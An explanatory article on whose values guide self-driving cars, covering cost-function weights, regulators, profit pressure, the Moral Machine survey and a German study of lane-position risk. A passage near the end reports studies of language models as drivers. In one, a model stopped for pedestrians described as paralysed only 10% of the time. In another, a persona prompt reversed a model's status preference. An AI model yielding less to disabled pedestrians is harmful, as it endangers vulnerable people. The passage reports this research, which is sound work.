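# Whose values guide self-driving cars: differences between cultures and groups, and the pull of profit

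## What a self-driving car has to decide, and who has a say

A self-driving car has a computer system that does all the driving, at least on some roads, with no human watching the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers and usually has nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers and managers decide in advance, for every car in the fleet, what a human driver would decide on the spot, such as how close to pass a cyclist or whether to slow down near a school. Their choices affect how much danger different people face.

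Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the main operator in the United States. It has 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*) and, by its own count, makes more than half a million trips a week on city streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its territory, about the size of Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Two smaller companies, Zoox and Motional, sell driverless rides in Las Vegas, according to the independent tracking site Robocab Radar (2026, *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles*).

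China's largest robotaxi operator is Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu and whose competitors include Pony AI and WeRide, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). By October Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities, was running a commercial driverless service in Dubai and was testing in London and Hong Kong, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), which reports on Baidu's quarterly results. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, the month it began driving invited passengers around Zagreb with no human at the wheel, according to its notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries by the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

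### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation. At level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at level 2 it does both. At all three levels the human remains the driver and must watch the road, so levels 1 and 2 are called driver assistance.

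At level 3, the system drives by itself on certain roads. The human may look away but has to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over within its set area and conditions, because it can bring the car to a safe stop on its own. Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are level 4. A level 5 car would drive anywhere a person could, but no company offers one.

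### How the car picks a movement

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that estimates, as probabilities, what is around the car and where each thing will go next. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, gives the example of a car that has to decide whether to change lanes. Its software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear.

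To answer, the software needs a number for how bad each outcome would be. The standard method is a cost function, a formula that scores each possible movement:

$$\text{cost of a movement} = \sum_i p_i \, w_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the movement leads to bad event $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the designers gave that event. They also gave weights to delay and a jerky ride. The software calculates a weighted total for each of many candidate movements and chooses the movement with the lowest.

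Goodall borrows a worked case from a patent that Google received in 2015. A car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could edge into the left lane to see better. Leaving aside two small entries for lost sensor information, the inventors scored the risks of that move like this:

| What could go wrong | Weight | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
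| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The move spoils a right turn that the car had planned | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall points out that the weights are only examples, and that Google may never have used such a system. The four crash risks together come to 6.5, while the spoiled turn in the last row comes to 50. On these weights, hitting a pedestrian counts as much as spoiling 2,000 right turns. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and no choice is neutral, because leaving a harm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero.

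Newer systems often learn much of their driving from data, so there may be no such table to inspect. Pony AI describes training its software by reinforcement learning, in which the software drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and adjusts itself according to the results. The designers still have to define a good result, so the scoring still contains weights, but they are much harder to identify in the finished product. Goodall saw this as an argument for explicit tables, because investigators could retrace the car's calculations after a crash and find out why it acted as it did.

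### The trolley problem and ordinary driving

Most popular writing about the ethics of self-driving cars starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the driving version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, too close for the car to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. A dilemma scenario is an imagined crash like this, where someone must be hit and the car can choose whom.

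Goodall thinks these scenarios are useful for bringing out people's intuitions and exposing bad rules. Suppose a car always minimises total injury and has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. It will always hit the one with the helmet, which punishes that rider for taking precautions. Many people would call that unfair, and a designer would want to know about it before programming the rule into cars.

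The trolley problem is a poor picture of driving, though. It offers two options with certain outcomes, while a real driver has dozens of options and almost everything in road safety is a matter of probability. Hardly anyone ever faces a trolley problem. But a weak example doesn't seem to me enough reason to call the ethics of self-driving cars a waste of time, as critics sometimes do. Even a driver who swerves slightly to give a jaywalker more room takes on a little risk for a stranger's sake. Across millions of miles, such small risks lead to actual injuries. A car's risk distribution is how its ordinary driving divides those risks among road users.

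### Four places where values enter

Values enter most obviously through the weights in the cost function, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how much those weights can hide. A car on a 50 km/h street approaches a parked van, and a child could step out from behind it. The designers could have the car slow to 30 km/h for the 42 metres around the van. That stretch would then take about 5 seconds instead of 3 (ignoring the braking and speeding up). Over a million passes, the extra 2 seconds add up to about 556 hours, or $11,100 at $20 an hour.

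If slowing would prevent 0.3 serious injuries over those million passes, designers who don't slow the car accept those injuries to keep the $11,100. They have valued a serious injury at under about $37,000, even if no one at the company ever mentioned such a figure. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 recommendation of $9.4 million to prevent one death, which is about 250 times as much, though a death is not equivalent to a serious injury. The $37,000 figure depends heavily on the 0.3, which nobody knows precisely in real life. The calculation also ignores that the passenger would lose the 2 seconds, while the child would suffer the injury.

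Safety distances raise the same issue. How far a car should stay behind the one in front depends on how hard the designer assumes that car might brake, and assuming the worst leaves a gap so long that other drivers keep cutting into it. For sideways distance, Goodall discusses a patent in which a car on a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving away from the truck lowers the total expected harm, since a crash with the small car would be milder, but it also shifts some risk from truck drivers to the drivers of small cars, who never agreed to it and may well be poorer.

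Companies also choose which roads and conditions their cars drive in. A company that keeps its cars off freeways, or out of snow, gives up rides to reduce risk. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It resumed in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another construction zone, near Burlingame in California, and six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo answered that the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, but road workers still bore added risk while passengers got quicker trips.

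The last decision is when to launch, which requires a safety bar, the level of safety a car must reach before it may use public roads. The bar could be the safety of an average driver, that of a sober and attentive one, or ten times better than either. Showing that a car meets it can also take a long time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that test fleets might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety statistically. A company that launches before then puts other people at risk, but if it waits for certainty, people may die in crashes that its cars would have avoided.

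### Who controls what

Developers, meaning the companies and their engineers, have the most direct control. They set the weights and distances, propose which roads the cars use, and pick the launch date. They also know far more than anyone else about how the cars fail.

Regulators decide what the law permits, and their powers vary a good deal. The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can later investigate and demand a recall. California also requires permits from its DMV for testing and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as the freeway ban shows. They seldom set the weights in a car's cost function and may never see them.

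Ethicists sit on commissions, advise companies and publish arguments, but they have no direct control, so their influence depends on whether someone with power takes their advice. The public has influence as buyers, passengers, voters and survey respondents. Pedestrians have the least influence, because even someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi can't avoid meeting one at a crossing.

Much of the research on public opinion asks people what a car should do. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online survey of dilemma scenarios. The answers are evidence of what people prefer, and showing that a preference is right takes a further argument. If nine in ten respondents somewhere wanted cars to take less care around homeless people, a designer would have no duty to build that in. Preferences still matter, because the people who bear a risk have a claim to be heard about it, and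 because a car that most of a city finds repugnant will not last long there. Asking ethicists instead does not settle what a car should do, since they disagree with one another.

### What profit does to the decision

Most developers are companies with investors. In the simplest economic model, such a company does whatever earns the most profit, which is compatible with good conduct when good conduct is profitable. The worry is that commercial considerations such as speed, cost or sales will crowd ethical ones out of its decisions.

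Pressure to make a profit can lead a company to cut testing short to meet a launch date that managers have promised to investors. To save money, the company may remove a sensor, or the second person in a test car. It may publish only the flattering numbers, or give a regulator only part of the story after a crash. Because the buyer is the one paying, it may also be tempted to design for the buyer, for instance by protecting the people in the car at greater risk to people outside.

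Self-driving car companies face real financial pressure. 虎嗅网 reports that in 2022 Pony AI's chief executive, Peng Jun, told all staff that the company's first goal was to survive. Four years later Pony AI and WeRide were both expanding fast and still losing money, according to 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). But this pressure doesn't prove that profit crowded out other values, because a decision can be both profitable and right. That claim needs evidence that, in a particular decision, people at the company knew of a danger or a duty and put money or speed ahead of it.

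The opposing view is that crashes are bad for business, so profit and safety pull the same way. There is decent evidence for this. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025, and credits its safety record. Because of its trouble in California, Waymo lost freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including four that either had no incident in the DMV's order or are outside the state.

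The argument is strongest for a large company that expects to be around in ten years and whose failures end up on video. It is weaker for a company that may run out of money within months, because serious crashes are rare and a small fleet with thin safety margins probably won't have one before then. Insurance premiums track the claims that insurers expect to pay, so they leave out harms that don't lead to claims, such as frightening a cyclist or slightly raising a small car's chance of a crash when the robotaxi beside it keeps away from a truck.

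## The Moral Machine survey: whom people in different countries would spare

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide who should die when a self-driving car can't save everyone. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and three other institutions launched it in June 2016, and it went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on almost 40 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. People who claim that cultures want different things from self-driving cars usually cite these results.

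### Thirteen crashes per session

Visitors see a series of scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail in front of a pedestrian crossing. Two drawings show who dies if the car stays on course and who dies if it swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving sends the car into a concrete barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor clicks on one of the two outcomes to answer "What should the self-driving car do?", and the next scenario appears.

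Each session has 13 scenarios. The website's software assembles them from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog, and puts one to five characters on each side. Twelve of the scenarios test six factors, with two for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status.

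The software also randomly varies three other factors in every scenario: whether a group dies because the car stays on course or because it swerves, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth scenario is completely random. Excluding such random scenarios, there are about 26 million possible ones, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

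With 40 million decisions, Awad and colleagues could separate the influence of each of nine factors from the others. Most surveys could not test that many at once, because the combinations would require far too many respondents. The separation was possible because the survey mixed the factors at random. Young groups were as likely as old ones to be in the car, in the other lane or crossing against the signal, so if visitors spared the young more often, age was the reason.

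### How to read the effect sizes

For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the formula is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

This number is called the average marginal component effect. It would be 0 if age made no difference and 1 if visitors always spared the younger group. It was 0.49. Since a younger group always faced an older one in these scenarios, the probabilities of sparing the young and sparing the old add up to 1, so visitors spared the young in about 75% of cases and the old in about 25%.

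The strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets, followed by more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Weaker preferences favored, in descending order, pedestrians who cross legally over those who don't, high-status people over low-status people, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course, with an effect of 0.06, or about 53% against 47%. The status comparison was between executives and homeless people, because the researchers left out doctors, pregnant women and criminals.

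The survey also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult and 16 points less likely to spare a cat, and a criminal ranked below a dog.

An average of this kind combines how many people care about a factor with how much they care. An effect of 0.49 could mean that nearly everyone leans towards saving the young. But the effect would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always saved the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, in which case most people would want a car that ignores age.

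### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They converted each effect into a score for how far a country was above or below the average country. An algorithm then merged the most similar countries step by step, which revealed three large clusters.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with separate subgroups for Scandinavian and English-speaking countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America but also includes France and some territories that France has governed. The same clusters appeared among visitors who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation can't explain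 them.

The Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference than the other two for sparing the young and for sparing people of high status, while the Southern cluster had a much stronger one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had a similar moderate preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians, and a similar slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

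### Strength and direction

These are differences in the strength of people's preferences, but readers often mistake them for differences in direction. Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine about natural and artificial intelligence, wrongly reported that Chinese and Japanese participants tended to save older people at the expense of younger ones. The paper plots the preference for the young in 87 countries, including China and Japan, on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6, and no country comes near zero, which would mean no preference. At 0.4, visitors spare the young in 70% of cases, and at 0.6, in 80%.

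The mistake is easy to make, because the best-known charts show relative scores. On the Moral Machine's public website, the country with the weakest preference scores 0.00 and the country with the strongest scores 1.00. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists some of these scores. For sparing the young, China has 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. Japan's 0.00 for sparing more lives means only that it ranked last of 117 countries, all of which may still prefer to spare more lives.

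Visitors preferred to spare women in all but a few countries, which is the closest any preference came to a real reversal between countries. Almost half a million visitors also filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these divided them into groups with opposite preferences. Men, for instance, were less inclined than women to spare female characters, but they still spared them more often than male ones.

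The strength of a preference matters when two factors conflict. If a car must hit either one child or two pensioners, people in a country who care a lot about age and little about numbers might save the child, while people with the reverse priorities would save the pensioners. When only one factor is at stake, a car that followed the local majority would nearly always do the same thing in Japan as in Canada.

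### What goes along with the differences

Awad and colleagues compared each country's preferences with its culture, economy and institutions. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of countries agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| National characteristic | Stronger preference for sparing | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives | 0.50 | 87 |
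| Individualism | The young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Economic inequality | People of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Income per person | Those who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Those who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Women | 0.29 | 104 |

The researchers offer plausible explanations for most of these differences. Individualistic cultures stress the value of each person, so each extra life counts, while collectivist cultures stress respect for older members of the community. People in countries with weak institutions often see rules broken, so they may be more forgiving of someone who crosses on red. People in unequal countries may grow used to treating rich and poor differently, or they may have had weaker egalitarian norms to begin with.

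These are correlations between national averages, and the smaller ones are weak. At a correlation of 0.30, many countries with good courts still judge jaywalkers mildly. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the 87 countries provide less independent evidence than 87 unrelated ones would. The relationships held when the researchers controlled for several other national characteristics, but they don't claim to have found the causes.

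They also conclude from the correlations that the survey picked up something about national cultures, which seems sound. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its answers differed too, with a correlation of 0.49. If visitors had clicked at random, or if the website had attracted the same sort of person everywhere, the answers would hardly line up with measures that other researchers had collected for other purposes.

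### Who took part

The visitors were self-selected. About 70% of those who filled in the survey were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The website was available in ten languages, but not in Hindi, Urdu or Indonesian, so the participants in some very large countries were probably not typical of the population.

Awad and colleagues tested how much their unrepresentative sample affected the results for the United States. They gave more weight to underrepresented groups until the mix of age, gender, income and education matched census data. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the slight preference for pedestrians over passengers. The method assumes, for example, that 60-year-old women who play the Moral Machine think like those who don't, which may be false.

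Studies that did not rely on visitors to the website provide better evidence. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population. They gave about half of them a simpler version of the same forced choices, and the preferences went in the same direction as those on the website. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) describes a virtual reality experiment in which participants drove a car and had to hit one of two people, who could be a child, an adult or an old man. They also tended to spare the younger one.

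Comparisons between countries are less reliable, because the visitors may be unusual in different ways in different places. Results for small countries are also more affected by chance. If 101 people each complete one session, they produce 202 decisions about age. Chance alone could then move their country's effect by about 0.12 in either direction, which is a large shift on a scale marked from 0.4 to 0.6 for the 87 countries. Chance could therefore determine which cluster a very small country falls into, but it isn't a problem for the contrast between large countries such as China and the United States.

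### Forced choices and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that a person's age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray thought this made people appear to want discrimination, so they had half of their sample choose whom to save and gave the other half a third option, to treat both groups equally. In the choice between men and women, 87.7% of the people who had to pick one group saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

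In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray tested whether people had liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. They reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Obeying the law was the exception, since 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people chose a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of lives and whether it would have to swerve, over one that also considered age, gender and status.

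In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that wording still had a large influence. They argued that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which fewer people would presumably choose. Even the milder rewording in the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

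The reply also reports previously unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The table compares their answers with those from Bigman and Gray's first study, listing the preferences from strongest to weakest on the Moral Machine.

| Preference on the Moral Machine | Most common slider answer | Most common answer with a third option |
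|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Spare humans | Not asked |
| More lives over fewer | Spare more | Spare more |
| Young over old | Spare the young | Treat equally |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Spare the law-abiding | Treat equally |
| High over low status | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Fit over large | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Women over men | Treat equally | Treat equally |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Treat equally | Treat equally |
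| Staying on course over swerving | Treat equally | Treat equally |

The sliders nudged visitors towards their earlier answers, because each one started at a position the website had estimated from their forced choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Over 99% moved at least one slider, but many left others where they were. Equality still came out ahead for status, fitness and gender, even though this tendency should have worked against it. Awad and colleagues accept that their original result on status probably reflects a bias that people would not want anyone to act on.

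With both methods, most people wanted to save more lives and didn't want cars to choose victims by status, fitness or gender. The results differ on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users leaned towards saving the young. The 0.49 from the forced choices doesn't resolve this difference, because a large minority who always save the child could produce it by themselves.

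### Certain deaths and broken brakes

In every scenario, the car identifies the people in front of it without error, and it is certain who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. This certainty limits how designers can use the answers. Suppose that staying in lane gives a 10% chance of killing a child, and moving over gives a 15% chance of killing a 70-year-old. The survey didn't measure how people weigh age against probability, so its results don't show which option they would choose. A real car would also sometimes mistake a short adult for a child. Later researchers have therefore asked people how a car should distribute small everyday risks.

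An engineer might add that a car with enough time and control to choose whom to hit could usually just stop. Rough arithmetic supports this for city streets. A car doing 50 km/h on a dry road, able to brake or turn at about 7 metres per second squared, needs around 14 metres to stop. Moving 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane takes about a second, during which the car also travels 14 metres forward, so if it has room to change lanes, it has room to stop. A smaller swerve needs less space, so some dilemmas remain. At 100 km/h the argument fails, because stopping takes about 55 metres and changing lanes only 28, but pedestrian crossings are rare on roads that fast.

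The Moral Machine avoids the objection by having the brakes fail, which makes its crashes even rarer. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree beforehand on what the car should do, however rare the dilemma. They add that nobody knows how often human drivers face such dilemmas, since drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them.

A car does need some rule, but that doesn't mean the rule should mention age or status. "Brake as hard as possible, and steer only where nobody is" also covers the rare cases, and it doesn't require the car to guess anyone's age or income. To include such features, a designer would have to build and test software to recognise them, for crashes that may almost never happen.

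### Popular preferences as a guide to design

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, use the Moral Machine as an example of the naturalistic fallacy, which is inferring what is right from what people do or believe. They imagine a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less than other people. Cars that followed that culture's preferences would have the prejudice built in. Designers could leave ethnicity out of the survey, as the Moral Machine did, but that is itself an ethical choice, and they still wouldn't have examined the remaining preferences.

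Bigman and Gray make a similar point with a thought experiment. If the website had forced visitors to choose between sparing black people and white people, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would have concluded that the public wanted cars to discriminate by race.

The criticism is correct, but Awad and colleagues mostly avoid the fallacy. They write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, even on sparing children. They argue that public opinion still matters because people must be willing to buy these cars and tolerate them on the road, and because there will be a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child to save someone older. A government that wants cars to ignore age should expect this and have its explanation ready.

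That is a good reason to study public opinion, though it gives opinion a limited role. It also makes the argument partly commercial. A company that protected some people less because its customers preferred it would be choosing who gets hurt based on sales. People's reluctance to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers also suggests that what they accept in a survey may differ from what they will pay for.

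### Should cars follow local preferences?

Chinese companies already operate robotaxis in Dubai and Zagreb, so whose values an exported car should follow is a practical question. One argument for local values is that the people who will live alongside the cars bear the risk, so they have a better claim to decide how to share it than engineers on another continent. A single worldwide standard would probably reflect the values of the countries that build the cars and write most of the research.

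For example, people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, and in many cities there may be no other practical way to cross the road. If a foreign manufacturer gave jaywalkers less protection because people in its home country disapprove of them, it would endanger them for doing something their own neighbours consider normal.

The preference for sparing high-status people is a reason not to adapt cars to local preferences. It is strongest in the most unequal countries, so a car that adapted to it would protect homeless people least where the gap between rich and poor is widest. The people who would lose from such a rule are also the least likely to have taken part in an online survey. A prejudiced setting would affect many more cars than a prejudiced driver does, because the whole fleet would share it. Local rules would also be awkward when cars cross borders.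 France is in the Southern cluster and many other European countries are in the Western one, so a car leaving France might have to switch to a different rule about whom to save.

The survey gives less support for adapting cars to local values than its fame suggests. Countries mostly agree on the direction of preferences, such as saving more lives. On status, fitness and gender, most people chose equal treatment when given that option. It therefore seems reasonable to adapt cars to how people in a city walk and drive, but not to local views about whose life is worth more. Age is a harder case, and Germany's ethics commission has already opposed using it.

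Bigman and Gray surveyed only Americans and Britons, and the published slider results combine all countries, so we don't know whether people in very unequal countries would want discrimination even when offered equality. If they would, that would weaken the claim that everybody really prefers equal treatment, but it wouldn't make the discrimination right.

### Language models and the same dilemmas

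Researchers have also put these scenarios to language models, the software behind chatbots, which some developers are trying out as drivers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions and found that a tenfold increase in size brought a model about 21% closer to the average human answers, most of which came from Western countries. Models match individual countries' answers less closely. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites a test in which most of 19 models agreed only weakly with each country's preferences. Models can also reverse a preference where human groups do not. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to answer as a progressive person, and it switched from favouring people of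 high status to favouring those of low status. The six models in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) could pass the decision on and did so in 68% to 100% of cases, but a car with a second left has no time for that. The newest results, from September 2026, concern stopping for pedestrians. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), most of the models typically stopped almost every time, but Qwen-3 had a median stopping rate of about 70%, and it stopped only 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed.

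## The eight-country study: how people want everyday traffic risk shared

A self-driving car in the middle lane of a busy road has to choose how much room to leave on each side. Moving away from one vehicle brings it closer to another, so it distributes risk even when there is no crash. The Moral Machine couldn't show how people want cars to make this choice, because somebody was certain to die in every scenario. Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany about it in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

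### The lane-position task

Participants saw a drawing of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could drag the car left or right in 99 small steps. The neighbouring cars held between one and five people each. Krügel and Uhl told participants that a crash was very unlikely, that moving closer to a neighbour made a crash with it more likely, and that any crash would kill everyone involved. Red bars under the neighbours showed the chance of hitting each.

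Each participant judged only one of 29 situations. In some, a cyclist replaced the car on the right. In others, participants had to imagine sitting in the yellow car, which was otherwise empty.

The task avoids two weaknesses of the Moral Machine: its forced choices and the starting positions of its sliders. Participants could always leave the car in the middle. Krügel and Uhl randomized the yellow car's starting position, and that position had no measurable effect on where people left the car.

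### Fewest crashes or fewest deaths

The middle position has the lowest total chance of a crash. Risk climbs faster and faster as a gap narrows, so a car that leaves the middle adds more risk on one side than it removes on the other. But the middle doesn't necessarily have the lowest expected harm, which also depends on how many people each crash would kill:

$$\text{expected deaths} = n_L \, p_L + n_R \, p_R$$

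Here $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of people in the left and right cars, and $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the chances of hitting each. Suppose that five people are in the left car and one is in the right, with these invented chances per million passes:

| Per million passes | Car in the middle | Car moved right |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the left car (five people) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Crashes with the right car (one person) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
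| All crashes | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Expected deaths in the other two cars | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Moving the car right causes slightly more crashes but a quarter fewer deaths than keeping it in the middle. An engineer trying only to avoid collisions would therefore choose a different position from one trying to save lives.

Road planners already make this kind of trade. Krügel's (2024) dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, which has the same title as the German study, gives the example of roundabouts. Countries that follow Vision Zero, a policy of trying to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries, replace intersections with roundabouts. Roundabouts have more crashes overall but fewer serious ones, because drivers go more slowly.

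### What the German participants chose

When each neighbouring car held one person, participants put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they put it closer to the car with fewer people, and moved it further from the middle as the imbalance grew. When the yellow car was empty, each increase of one in the ratio of passengers moved it about 2.3 steps further from the fuller car. At five against one, it was roughly nine steps further away than at one against one, or about a fifth of the way from the middle to the edge. Participants gave weight to the number of possible victims, but they didn't put the car right up against the lone driver.

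They were also more reluctant to leave the middle when the fuller car was on the right. With one person on the left and five on the right, the average position of the empty car did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect a German traffic rule is the reason. Drivers in Germany must form an emergency lane between the far-left lane and the others, and participants may have had that habit in mind. If so, a survey like this partly measures local driving practice, which could differ between countries whose people have the same moral views.

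Most personal characteristics, including age, gender and attitude to financial risk, made no significant difference. The exception was whether participants solved a short arithmetic puzzle that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. When the yellow car was empty, the quarter who solved it kept about three steps further from the fuller car than the rest.

### Sitting in the car

Participants who imagined themselves in the yellow car placed it much as the others did. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, because the middle was the safest place for the passenger. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but wanted to ride in one that protected them. This is a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice for themselves leaves everyone worse off.

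Most participants knew that moving the car out of the middle would put them at greater risk. Krügel and Uhl checked this by inviting some of them back and describing a situation with five people on the left and one on the right. They asked 51 of them to put the car where the passenger had the lowest chance of a crash, and the average answer was 49.5 on the 99-step scale, almost exactly the middle. Another 57 compared two pictures, and 50 of them correctly picked the one with the car in the middle.

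Krügel and Uhl compare this to a burning building. Someone may be willing to go in for a child if there is a fair chance of coming out alive, but not if death is certain. That is plausible, but the sacrifice in the lane task was also unusually small, and most of the added risk fell on a stranger in the next car. In the example above, the passenger's risk rises by only 5%, from 2.0 to 2.1 per million, while the lone driver's rises by 50%. A smaller shift that raised the risk on the right by 20% and cut the risk on the left by 17% would raise the passenger's own risk by less than 2%.

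The result is therefore little evidence of whether people would accept a car that put them in much more danger for the sake of others. But a company could hardly argue that its passengers demand the safest possible lane position if most of them would accept a small extra risk to protect a full car.

The finding that sitting inside makes no difference is also less precise than it sounds. Someone who wanted the fewest deaths overall should move the car less far when riding in it, because each crash then kills one more person. The numbers at stake become six and two instead of five and one. If each step changes the two risks by a constant percentage, in opposite directions, the position with the fewest deaths is

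$$x^* = \frac{1}{2k}\ln\frac{n_L}{n_R}$$

steps to the right of the middle, where $k$ measures how quickly the risks change. Replacing 5/1 with 6/2 shortens the move by about a third. In the study, the shift per unit of the passenger ratio was 2.0 steps with the participant inside and 2.3 with the car empty. The margin of error on the 2.0 runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, so the data fit people who ignore their own death, people who count it like anyone else's, and people who count it somewhat more. They don't fit a population that thinks only of itself, which would have stayed in the middle.

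### Extra room for cyclists

German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it. When the car on the left held one person, the difference could have been chance. It was clearer when there were four or five people on the left. Participants then moved the yellow car towards the right, but less far if the person there was on a bicycle.

Every crash in the task was fatal for everyone, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability can't explain the extra room. Krügel and Uhl offer another possible justification, that cyclists endanger other people less than drivers do. Besides vulnerability, Goodall would consider whether people take on a risk voluntarily and whether they have consented to it.

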